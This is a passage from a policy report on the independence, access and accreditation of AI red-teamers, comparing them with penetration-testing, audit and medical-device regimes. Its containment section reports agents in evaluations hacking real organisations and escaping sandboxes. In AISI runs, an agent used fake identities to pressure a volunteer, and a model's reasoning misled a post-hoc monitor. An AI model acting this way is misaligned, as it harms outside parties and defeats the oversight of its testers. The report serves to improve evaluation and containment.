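The least demanding remedy is disclosure. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations. Charnock and colleagues quote one of them, "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Kalkar and colleagues cite the standard's guidance that people should not evaluate a company in which they or an immediate family member directly hold equity. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, has written its own rules expanding on the standard.

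AEF-1 is useful because testers can adopt it without waiting for a law. Readers will learn far more about how the work was done from a Transluce report than from most audit reports. But a developer can choose the tester and still satisfy a rule about shareholdings, and readers who learn about a conflict of interest have to guess how much it affected the findings.

A cooling-off period stops testers from taking a job with a company soon after testing it. OpenAI's protocols for its pilots include these periods and conflict disclosures (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) also suggests rotating evaluators, because people who work with a company for years can become too comfortable with it. Both measures are difficult in a small field, and Kalkar and colleagues note that the pool of qualified evaluators already overlaps heavily with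 developers' staff and the evaluators they contract. A new team also needs time to learn a company's systems, so replacing a few people at a time would be better than changing the whole team for every six-week engagement, which would waste much of the work.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* raises the problem of who controls the evaluators' notes. A developer that can review or delete them could remove the evidence for a finding without changing the report. To prevent this, the contract could have an outside party hold a copy of the notes in escrow in case of a dispute.

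None of these measures stops a developer from shopping around for a tester, which would require someone else to make the choice. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a bank to undergo a review by an independent "skilled person". Either the authority or the bank appoints the reviewer, and the bank pays in both cases. An AI regulator could make the appointment itself, choosing a red team from a list of accredited firms and billing the developer. The European Commission has a similar power to appoint its own experts, but that power is meant for cases in which the developer's evidence isn't enough.

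Kalkar and colleagues propose a larger change, in which the law would make companies pay into a common fund and an administrator would choose, assign and pay the testers. A separate body would decide which organisations were qualified to test. Neither the companies nor the testers would help govern the administrator. They base the proposal partly on the PCAOB, the US audit overseer, which collects mandatory fees from listed companies, and partly on the fees that drug companies have paid since 1992 towards the government's review of their products.

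Part of the fund would be a protected reserve for repeat tests and incident response, which neither the companies nor the original testers could veto. The reserve could pay for the second audits that Brundage and colleagues want, which developers would not be eager to commission. Another part of the fund would pay for training and for new entrants to the field.

With such a fund, testers would have to please the administrator instead of the developer, and an administrator with poor judgement could send the wrong team to every company. The administrator would also need to understand that a virologist and a penetration tester can't do each other's work. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that are involved in AI evaluation and might receive money from the fund, so they have an interest in the proposal, much as the testing firms that favour accreditation have an interest in accreditation.

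A proposal published by Tech Policy Press would be faster to start. Frontier companies would voluntarily pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help set up. The fund would make testers less dependent on any one company, but all the companies would have an interest in mild reports, and any of them could stop paying. Meta's Oversight Board gets some independence from its funder through a voluntary trust. Meta put $130 million into the irrevocable trust to cover six years of the board's work, and the trust, rather than Meta, holds the members' contracts. The board still needs Meta to top up the money.

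Governments could also pay for testing out of taxes, as they do for AISI and CAISI. That would settle who pays, but it wouldn't guarantee access to models. AISI, for example, lost early access to American models for seventeen days. A precedent for mixed funding is the research institute on the health effects of air pollution that the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers jointly fund. It keeps the committee that commissions studies separate from the one that reviews them.

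Who chooses the tester seems to matter more than who pays. If a regulator assigns a red team and sets its fee in advance, the developer has little influence over the report even though it pays. A developer may have more influence over an unpaid team if it picks the team and decides whether to invite it back. From 2028, Illinois will require auditors of large frontier developers to be financially independent of them, and state officials will have to decide what financial independence means for a firm that a developer chooses and pays every year.

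### What each level of access lets a tester find

An independent tester can still miss a flaw if it has too little access to the model. Charnock and colleagues sort access into levels. At the lowest, testers use the public interface and get only what customers get after launch.

| Access | What testers can do | What it helps them find |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Use the released model with its normal filters and usage limits | Jailbreaks that work in practice, but not reliably what the model could do without safeguards |
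| Black-box, before release | Ask questions and read answers, sometimes with the chain of thought, the filters off or a version that doesn't refuse | Dangerous abilities before launch, and whether a failed task was a refusal or a lack of ability |
| Grey-box | See some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | More precise results from the same number of runs |
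| White-box | Examine all the internals and train the model further | Hidden abilities that training can bring out, and signs that a model's stated reasons are not its real ones |

Charnock and colleagues combine these with the information testers get about the model and the time they have. Their lowest combined level, with black-box access and minimal information, might suit a minor update. They would reserve the highest for large jumps in ability, or for when the decision to launch depends on the result. They think the three levels match the European Code of Practice's standards of "appropriate" access, which the Code doesn't spell out.

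In earlier research, access to a model's internal state made red teaming more effective than questions alone. Deeper access also changed a conclusion in Anthropic's investigation of its own incidents. In July 2026 the company reported that Claude models had attacked real organisations during tests because they believed the targets were simulated. It based this explanation mainly on the models' written reasoning, and thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to a problem with the models' values.

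By September, Anthropic had revised its July conclusion. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it reran the models from chosen points in the records and edited the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 mostly kept attacking when the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Analysis of the model's internal activity weakly suggested that its statements did not always match its internal state. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness, and regrets making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what it wrote. An outside tester with only the written record would probably not have got past the July conclusion.

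The bank's testers are unlikely to get access to the internals of the developer's model, but the bank can show them the agent's instructions, permissions and activity logs without needing anyone else's approval. These may be more useful than the model's internals for testing an application.

Deeper access creates risks for developers. Grey-box access can let outsiders work out a model's size and design. A tester who works for several companies may carry ideas from one to another, even unintentionally. Developers can reduce these risks with accounts that expire, rooms where testers read documents without copying them, and software that lets testers run certain white-box analyses without receiving the weights.

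A secure enclave also protects the tester's secrets. It is a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look into. The developer loads the model and the tester loads the questions. The hardware then lets both sides verify which program is running, and releases only the results they agreed on. AISI and Anthropic used this approach in their small pilot with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. An institute could in principle use it to run classified questions on a secret model without either side seeing the other's material.

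Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require everyone to be online at the same time, and that such tools need to handle large computations more efficiently. Enclaves also suit fixed tests better than red teaming. A red-teamer has to read each refusal before planning the next attempt, so the enclave would have to release much more than a score.

### Testing without an invitation

Some people test AI systems without asking the developer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats, which has led to calls for a safe harbour, a company's promise not to sue or ban people who test its products in good faith and follow reasonable rules. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop that covered the law on outside evaluations. The keynote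 speaker at the workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, who also co-wrote the proposal for a common fund, criticised companies that "write their own tests".

The European Code's ban on retaliation is a limited safe harbour, because developers can write the criteria for admitting evaluators. A broader one would protect a student who finds a jailbreak by accident as well as a research group with a contract. It would still need limits, because someone who tricks the bank's live agent into revealing a real customer's address harms that customer, whatever the motive. The bank could avoid this by offering outsiders a copy of the agent with dummy accounts.

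A safe harbour is more useful if researchers also know where to report flaws. Software companies have long had their own reporting channels, but a flaw in one AI model often affects others, as Gray Swan's competition showed. A developer that receives a report has little reason to warn its competitors, so a shared channel would be better than one for each company.

Bounties are payments for finding valid flaws. Unlike a red team hired for a fixed fee, which gets paid even if it finds nothing, bounty hunters get paid only for success and may exaggerate how serious their findings are. Companies can correct for this by checking each report before paying. Bounties provide poor evidence that a system is hard to break, because people rarely report failed attempts, so a company that receives no reports can't tell how many people tried, if any.

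Open testing is valuable mainly because outsiders think differently. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that evaluators and developers' staff share social networks and ideas about risk, which could create a "monoculture". They also describe a proposal for red teams that include disabled people and accessibility experts, who might notice failures that a security specialist would miss. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites research showing that people from the Global South are consistently underrepresented among those who assess AI's social effects.

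Accreditation could widen access to testing or narrow it. Small, little-known firms gain the most from an official label, particularly in Singapore, where applying is free. Kalkar and colleagues also propose adjusting the requirements to an organisation's size, so that a small one could show written procedures and conflict-of-interest declarations instead of hiring a compliance team. But if developers refused access to anyone without accreditation, many academics and hobbyists would lose the little access they have.

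Companies that sell reports other people will rely on should have to show competence, and so should anyone who gets an unreleased model with its safeguards off. People who test a public product through its normal interface should not have to, because the developer has already decided that the product is safe enough for public use.

### Why containment is part of competence

Testers of powerful agents can also cause harm. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

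All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner, which Anthropic named in its July report as the security firm Irregular. Claude had to find secret information on a fictional company's network. It was told that it had no internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other and left the connection open. Neither had properly checked the connection or watched the runs live, although each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Claude was also given no limits on where it could search, and in one exercise the fictional company shared its name with a real website.

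In that exercise, Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it released malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. Two of the three organisations in the July report noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

AISI, a government tester, describes an incident of its own in its *Incident Report*. In late July, it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure what the models could do at their best. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code.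 The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI noticed the behaviour only on 28 July, three days after it began, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. It stopped everything within an hour. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, which probably encouraged it to look for prohibited ones. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

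Meta and Google have since confirmed similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and the Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

The cases call for different precautions. OpenAI's environment was closed, but its models got out, so it needed stronger containment. Anthropic and Irregular thought their environment was closed when it was open, and a check before each run could have revealed the mistake. AISI left its environment open on purpose but did not reconsider that decision quickly enough as models became more capable.

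Poor containment also makes test results unreliable. One of AISI's agents left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. Those runs were therefore not independent, and counting them as separate attempts would give a misleading success rate. If an agent spends hours attacking the wrong company, the tester learns little about how well it would have done on the exercise.

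### What testers now have to do

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them with new rules for every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the rules. Tests should run in an isolated environment with no internet access by default, and testers should verify this setup before every evaluation. They should first have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close human supervision and without internet access, and confirm that the exercise has a solution. Each prompt should state what the model may and may not do, using instructions such as "You should not access the internet" rather than a statement that there is no internet, which may turn out to be false. A live monitor should alert a human and end the run if the model goes outside its limits.

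AISI is making similar changes. In these exercises, its staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default, and new monitoring will be able to block actions as they happen.

Monitors also need testing. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour from its incidents, but a different monitor, which reviewed models' reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Testers should therefore also watch what a model does on the network, which is how AISI discovered its incident.

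Testers still need these precautions with newer models. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far these figures apply outside the simulation, but testers should not rely on a model to avoid harmful actions.

An accreditor could examine containment more easily than almost any other part of a red team's work. Nobody can list in advance every flaw a good red team should find, but an assessor can check whether a supposedly closed environment has an open connection. A practical exam could include a deliberate gap in the isolation, to see whether the applicant finds it before starting, and a harmless agent that tries to escape the test environment, to see how quickly somebody stops it. Singapore's published criteria for AI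 TAP do not mention containment. This omission matters less for chatbots than for agents that can move money or write code.

A common containment standard would also limit developers' discretion over who tests their models. At present Anthropic writes the containment rules for testers of its own models, and could cite those rules to turn away a tester it disliked. If an independent body checked containment, a developer would find it harder to refuse a team that had passed.

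Strict requirements could still shut out small teams that know how to attack models but can't afford to build a secure laboratory. The field is already too concentrated. METR has an extendable eight-week agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents, and AISI intends to have METR review its own incidents. METR also has staff working inside Anthropic and is one of OpenAI's four assessors. A public laboratory could help by running a hardened test environment that smaller teams could book.

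## Whether accreditation improves testers: evidence from older regimes

A containment check would keep some careless firms off an accredited list, but it wouldn't make the remaining firms better at finding flaws. Accreditation might raise the quality of testing by pushing firms to improve or by driving weak ones out of the market, or it might only send more business to the listed firms and let them charge more. The ideal experiment would give accredited and unaccredited testers the same system and compare what they found. Penetration testers, product-security laboratories, financial auditors and medical-device assessors have worked under some form of official approval for many years, but most of the evidence from those fields comes from reviews of finished work, interviews with customers, and scandals.

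### Penetration testing

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approves companies to carry out penetration tests under CHECK, its scheme for the public sector and critical infrastructure. Customers choose and pay an approved company. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires each team to have a leader with at least a "Principal" title in security testing from the UK Cyber Security Council. The other members need the lower "Practitioner" title, and everyone needs security clearance. CHECK therefore requires individual testers as well as firms to qualify, whereas AI TAP accredits only firms.

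The standard also covers how companies carry out the work. If a customer wants a test that wouldn't help it understand its weaknesses, the company has to explain this, and if the customer insists, the company must record its advice in the report. Testers may use automated scanners, but a company that relies heavily on them without interpreting the results fails the standard. A similar rule would suit AI red teaming, where software can generate thousands of attacks and a long report with very little human thought.

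NCSC assesses companies when they join CHECK and then randomly samples their work during the year, according to the *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024). It can do this because companies must send it their reports on all systems classified below Secret. The results stay between NCSC and the company, so a customer can't find out which members did badly. To stay in the scheme, a company has to keep meeting the standard and regularly carry out CHECK tests. NCSC can also exclude a company after a background security check.

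According to the guide, NCSC has not assessed whether any CHECK member can analyse specialist technology, such as industrial control systems, and it tells buyers to verify suppliers' claims themselves. The standard sets minimum tests for networks and web applications but none for AI models, so membership is weak evidence that a firm can red-team a chatbot.

CREST, the industry body, plays a similar role in the private market. It examines a company's procedures, test methods and staff training, and requires the company to have a complaints process that lets customers escalate complaints to CREST. Customers again choose and pay the tester.

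The best evidence on both schemes is about a decade old. For *Analysis and recommendations for standardization in penetration testing and vulnerability assessment*, Knowles, Baron and McGarr interviewed 54 people, including 32 from testing companies and 15 from their clients. Most thought the schemes had made British firms more professional. Companies often said they had adopted security and quality management standards to gain approval.

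Their reports were much less impressive. One client described some as "basically a Nessus output in PDF format", meaning the testers had run a scanning program and sent its results. Another complained that CHECK reports rarely explained the underlying cause of a problem. Larger clients saw more variation in quality than smaller ones, perhaps because they bought more tests and had staff who could judge them. One client said that "you need to be an expert yourself to buy an expert". Accreditation is supposed to solve this problem, but clients struggled to tell providers apart even when some had CHECK or CREST approval.

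At that time, NCSC's predecessor reviewed CHECK reports and also asked each company once a year for two examples that best showed its technical ability. CREST didn't audit reports. Random sampling is clearly better than letting companies pick their best work, but the interviews came too early to show whether it raised quality. The interviews also recorded opinions of reports, which are an imperfect guide to how many flaws the testers found.

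Some of the problems came from the customers. Several CHECK clients believed that other organisations deliberately narrowed the scope of their tests to avoid bad results that could cause them trouble with the government. Even an excellent accredited tester can miss a serious weakness if it lies outside the agreed scope.

CREST later investigated a leak of material related to its own exams. In August 2020, documents bearing the branding of NCC Group, a large member company, appeared online. Muncaster reports in *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* that 25 of about 400 files contained material of concern related to the exams. The investigation found no sign that candidates had used the material to gain an advantage. CREST held NCC Group "vicariously responsible" for breaches by employees between 2012 and 2014, but imposed new security and process requirements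 instead of expelling it.

That may have been a fair penalty for old misconduct by a few people. An outside investigator gathered the facts, but a panel of NCC Group's industry peers decided what to recommend. A body whose members elect its leaders will probably find it hard to expel a large member.

### CREST's two AI schemes

CREST launched two AI accreditations in the summer of 2026, and buyers could easily confuse them. The one CREST announced on 28 July (Simpson, 2026) covers how a security firm uses AI in its own penetration tests. It is an optional module of the existing penetration-testing standard and adds requirements on governance, human oversight and telling clients about the use of AI. *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026) lists the first ten firms to pass. Any of them might be very good at using AI to find weaknesses in a bank's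 network and still have no experience of attacking a language model.

The accreditation for firms that test other people's AI, called Security Testing of AI, came four weeks later. It covers the testing of systems built on generative AI and large language models. CREST assesses the firm's technical expertise, staff competence, test methods, tools and quality controls. It also assesses how the firm identifies AI-specific risks and, as Tarre reports, what evidence it uses to support its conclusions.

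The scheme covers the whole system, including the model's instructions, the documents it retrieves, its memory, its tools and any other software that acts on its output. This suits the bank's agent better than AI TAP, which excludes risks from connections to other companies' systems. Firms outside CREST's membership can apply, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*, but every applicant must hold CREST's ordinary penetration-testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. That requirement makes sense for testing an agent that can move money, but it will be a nuisance for small teams that are skilled at jailbreaks and don't want to test networks.

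CREST can therefore build on an established process, but it still has the old problem of checking firms' work after approving them. The interviews suggest that assessing firms' methods and staff will raise the minimum standard without making reports consistently good. Sampling their AI test reports, as NCSC samples reports under CHECK, would be a better way to judge quality than asking firms to describe how they write them.

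### Tests that financial regulators supervise

Financial regulators follow the tests themselves as well as approving testers. In Britain they use CBEST, in which testers imitate real attackers on the live systems of important financial firms. The regulators require the tests, and the firms commission them. CREST accredits the testers, and RegTech Analyst's *Prism Infosec joins elite CBEST group to secure UK banks* put the number of accredited companies at only 16.

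The European Central Bank's equivalent framework is TIBER-EU. Similar tests are now compulsory for many large institutions under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), and significant banks must have one at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). The bank pays for the test and chooses the testers, but a public authority must validate the choice.

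The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. An external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years each. The testers must supply at least five references and carry insurance against misconduct and negligence. The active attack should last at least 12 weeks, about three times the minimum that the European Code of Practice suggests for an entire typical AI model evaluation.

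The authority assigns a manager to each test and takes part in every phase. The bank's security staff don't know about the test, because knowing would make them more alert than usual. If the testers get stuck, the few bank employees who know about it can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, provided that the authority agrees. The testers can then find weak inner defences even if a strong outer one has stopped them. AI developers do something similar when they switch off their filters so that a red team can test the underlying model.

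The Bank of England calls CBEST "a highly effective regulatory assessment tool" in its *2025 CBEST Thematic*. The tests do find problems. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reports that financial firms often failed to configure their systems securely. But accredited companies carry out all CBEST tests, so the results include no comparison with unaccredited testers. If the tests are effective, the reason may be the length of the attack, the use of live systems or the official watching every phase, rather than accreditation.

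DORA doesn't require testers to be accredited. They must either be certified by an accreditation body in an EU country or follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 27 DORA*. In exceptional circumstances, financial firms can hire external testers who don't meet some of the detailed requirements, if they address the extra risk and record how. European regulators seem to care more about controlling the test than about whether the tester is certified.

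### Common Criteria laboratories

The Common Criteria are used to certify the security of IT products such as smart cards and firewalls. The British government cited them as a warning that certification can be slow and expensive. A product's maker lists its security claims, then chooses and pays a laboratory to test them. To do this work, laboratories generally must hold and keep both ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation and a licence from a national certification body. The certification body monitors each evaluation, reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate. AI TAP has no equivalent review of each evaluation.

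The makers get access to foreign markets in return. More than 30 countries have agreed to recognise one another's certificates, and they periodically examine each other's certification bodies. Similar recognition for AI testing would help a Singaporean red team sell its reports in Germany. But governments have found it hard to trust foreign results for more demanding evaluations. In 2014 they limited recognition mostly to tests against jointly agreed requirements for a type of product, and to the lower general levels of evaluation. Before that, they recognised certificates up to a higher level.

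An evaluation usually involves a wait of six months to a year, and a thorough one can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Each certificate covers a particular version of a product, so a customer may have to choose between the tested version and a newer one that fixes a known flaw. Customers for AI products would face this choice constantly.

It is unclear how much this spending improves security. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed the American scheme in 2006 and found that a lack of performance measures made it hard to show whether evaluations had improved products. Since 2002, US policy had required agencies to buy evaluated security products for national security systems, so makers had a good reason to pay for a certificate whether or not it made their products more secure.

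Expert laboratories can also all miss the same flaw. In 2024, Thomas Roche of the French security firm NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack on cryptographic software that the chipmaker Infineon used in secure chips. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 of the most demanding Common Criteria evaluations. It was hard to exploit because an attacker needed physical access to the device and specialised equipment, but these evaluations are supposed to consider well-equipped attackers. Because the laboratories had all missed it, their clean reports were much weaker evidence of security than their number suggested. Accredited AI red teams that work from the same list of known jailbreaks could likewise miss the same vulnerabilities.

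### Financial auditors

American audit firms used to review one another. In January 2002, a month after Enron went bankrupt, its auditor Arthur Andersen announced that it had passed a review by Deloitte. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) later that year. Audit firms must register with the PCAOB before they can audit listed companies, and it can fine them or revoke their registration. The audited company still pays the auditor, and its board's audit committee appoints the firm.

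The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and other firms at least once every three years. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. If the auditor didn't, the audit counts as deficient, though the client's accounts may still be correct. The PCAOB publishes these findings. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private unless the firm doesn't address them to its satisfaction within 12 months. It released such criticisms from two reports in September 2026 (PCAOB 2026).

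The latest inspection results look very good. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, report 2025 deficiency rates of 5 per cent at Deloitte and at Ernst & Young, 9 per cent at PwC and 13 per cent at KPMG. The four firms' combined rate rose from 12 per cent in 2020 to 26 per cent in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025.

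CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that the inspectors may have become more lenient. It puts the odds that chance explains the latest fall at 1 in 14,000. It also notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced almost all of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. The dates on the four reports span nine weeks, whereas the previous year's reports all had the same date. This might mean that some firms persuaded the new board to remove findings, although the article describes this as speculation about a confidential process.

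Other figures complicate that explanation. The two other large firms inspected every year had deficiency rates in the 30s in 2025 (Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms*), and inspectors found faults in 66 per cent of the brokerage audits they examined that year (Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026)). Inspectors were clearly still finding problems, though a board that was lenient only with the biggest firms could produce the same pattern. The improvement had also started under the previous, tougher leadership. The Big Four probably did get better, but by less than the fall in their deficiency rate from 20 to 8 per cent suggests.

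Enforcement has become less active. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 completed actions over audits in 2025 before the former chair left in July, and five in the rest of the year. A similar body for AI auditors would need protection from political pressure as well as from the firms it inspected.

Older academic research gives better evidence that inspection works. Foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States must also register with the PCAOB, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors who could be inspected with those who could not. Auditors who could be inspected were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.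 Countries that admitted inspectors may have differed in other ways, but because all the auditors were registered, the study suggests that the prospect of inspection improved audits in a way that registration alone did not.

Average audit quality can also rise because weaker firms leave the market, even if no individual auditor improves. In *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011), Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies after the 2002 reforms, and that these firms tended to be worse than those that stayed.

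### Notified bodies and the PIP implants

Notified bodies were checking riskier medical devices long before the AI Act gave them a role in AI. The manufacturer chooses and pays the body, as under that Act. The worst failure of this arrangement involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received its implants.

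PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large and well-known German certifier. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. During that time it never inspected PIP's business records, which might have shown what silicone the company was buying, and never had the implants tested. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. TÜV Rheinland maintained, correctly, that PIP had deceived it too, but checks that work only on honest companies are of limited use. A developer could deceive a red team in the same way by preparing a special version of its model for the testers.

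The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the old law placed no general duty on notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to act if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. National law decided whether they owed compensation to patients, and German and French courts then spent years on that question. In 2021 a Paris appeal court held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, more than a decade after the fraud came to light.

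The EU tightened its supervision of notified bodies in 2013. Experts from the European Commission and other member states began joining national authorities' assessments of these bodies, which made it harder for a lenient authority to protect a weak body. The number of notified bodies fell from about 80 to fewer than 60 within a few years. A new regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires them to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test samples. They must also rotate their auditors and carry liability insurance.

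These reforms directly address what went wrong at PIP, but they left too few qualified notified bodies to certify all the devices that needed it. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of many existing devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply. The reforms removed some weak assessors, but it is much harder to tell whether devices have become safer. AI has even fewer qualified assessors, so a sudden demand for strict accreditation could leave companies waiting for tests or push regulators into accepting poor tests.

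### Better testers or busier ones

There is strong evidence that official approval creates demand, because governments often make approval a requirement. CHECK companies can bid for public-sector work that other firms can't, and Common Criteria laboratories benefit when agencies have to buy evaluated products. Accreditors also encourage demand. CREST tells financial firms that DORA "explicitly requires" them to engage "suitable and accredited testers", although the same page later mentions the alternative of following a code of conduct. A bank that reads only the first sentence might think it has to hire an accredited firm.

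Evidence on price is thinner. A short list such as CBEST's probably lets its members charge more, but a good tester would also charge more without the label. Testing companies told Knowles and colleagues that clients chose mainly on cost, even with CHECK and CREST in place. This weakens the argument that accreditation will stop cheap, careless testers from undercutting careful ones. Accreditation may exclude the worst firms, but a customer who sees the same label on two bids still has a reason to take the cheaper one.

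Testing quality seems to improve most when someone inspects testers' finished work and can remove bad testers. Lamoreaux's study is the most direct evidence for this, and the departures of small auditors and notified bodies also support it. Approval based on procedures and qualifications made penetration-testing firms more orderly, but the quality of their reports still varied widely. TÜV Rheinland was officially designated throughout the years it missed PIP's fraud.

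### What would carry over to AI

AI lacks the stable standards that auditors and Common Criteria laboratories work to. PUBLIC's *Ofcom Tech Accreditation Landscape* (2023), written for Britain's communications regulator, studied 11 accreditation schemes and found that mature approaches don't always suit new technologies, even within the same industry. It recommended principles over detailed rules where possible. The study took seven weeks and relied on desk research, but evidence from penetration testing supports its advice. Knowles and colleagues' interviewees strongly opposed a formal standard for individual testers' skills, partly because techniques changed too fast. They wanted common terms and better reports instead. An AI scheme could similarly specify what testers must record and leave them free to devise their own attacks.

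Attacks can be hard to repeat, but inspectors could still assess a red team's work without repeating them. PCAOB inspectors don't repeat a whole audit to decide whether the auditor did enough work. An inspector of red teams could read the logs and check whether the testers tried varied attacks, followed up near misses and had enough evidence for their conclusion. This would catch a firm that only ran an automated script and reported it as expert red teaming. It wouldn't reveal every missed flaw, so occasional repeat tests by a second team would still be useful.

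AI accreditors should therefore borrow inspection first. The AI Verify Foundation could require accredited firms to submit their reports, then examine a random sample, as NCSC does. Companies may object because the reports describe weaknesses in their products, but NCSC already keeps reports on weaknesses in government systems in a restricted repository. The foundation should also publish how many reports failed and explain any change in how it selects or grades them. Otherwise, as with the Big Four, outsiders could not tell whether better results came from better testers or a more lenient inspector. Brundage and colleagues add that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers should fund independent studies of audit quality and publish the results, which would also let outsiders check the inspector.

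Liability rules are harder to apply to AI testing. Nobody should be able to sue a red team merely because a criminal found a jailbreak the team had missed, since even excellent testers miss things. Testers should instead be held responsible for claiming to have run tests they didn't run, or for ignoring an obvious warning. An insurance requirement like DORA's would help an injured client recover its losses from a small firm. AI TAP checks that firms are financially sustainable, but its published criteria don't mention insurance. The courts took so long over PIP that a scheme shouldn't rely on lawsuits to keep testers careful.

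AI TAP already resembles the older regimes in who pays the testers, but it has much less checking of their work.

| Regime | Who approves testers | Who pays them | How others check their work | What can cost them approval | Evidence on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration testing | NCSC for CHECK; CREST for its own schemes and CBEST | The customer | NCSC samples CHECK reports; financial authorities follow the tests they require | Failing to meet the scheme's standard; serious misconduct | Firms became more professional, but interviewees found reports very uneven |
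| Common Criteria | National accreditation and certification bodies | The product's maker | A certification body reviews each evaluation | Losing accreditation or a licence | Little measurement of benefits; laboratories have shared blind spots |
| US financial audit | PCAOB | The audited company | PCAOB inspects selected audits and publishes findings | Serious violations | Inspection probably improves audits; the latest deficiency rates are hard to interpret |
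| EU medical devices | National authorities, with joint European assessments | The manufacturer | Authorities monitor and reassess notified bodies | Failing to meet the requirements for designation | PIP exposed weak checks; some bodies left after the reforms; the effect on device safety is unclear |
| AI TAP | AI Verify Foundation | The company that commissions the test | The foundation assesses firms at entry and renewal; its criteria mention no sampling of client reports | Failing to renew after 12 months | None yet, since the first accreditations date from October 2026 |

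## What a finding should lead to

The mildest response to a finding is to advise the developer privately and let it decide what to fix. AISI and CAISI mostly do this, and Singapore's Sandbox keeps results between the tester and the client. Companies agree to tests more readily on these terms, and attackers don't get a list of working jailbreaks. But a company can ignore the advice without its customers finding out.

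In July 2026 Singapore also issued voluntary guidelines for a chatbot "info card", which Josephine Teo compared to a medicine label, according to Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026). The card should tell users about the chatbot's limitations, safety practices and use of data. A bank could presumably meet the safety-practices part by writing that it red-teams its chatbot, without giving the attack success rate.

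A large customer can refuse to buy without evidence. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require evidence when they buy, so that careful developers don't lose out to rivals. Certificates suit buyers who can't judge a technical report. Under the EU's AI Act, a notified body can refuse to issue a certificate, and can later suspend or withdraw one if the provider doesn't correct a problem in time. AI TAP has no equivalent power because it accredits testers and doesn't certify products.

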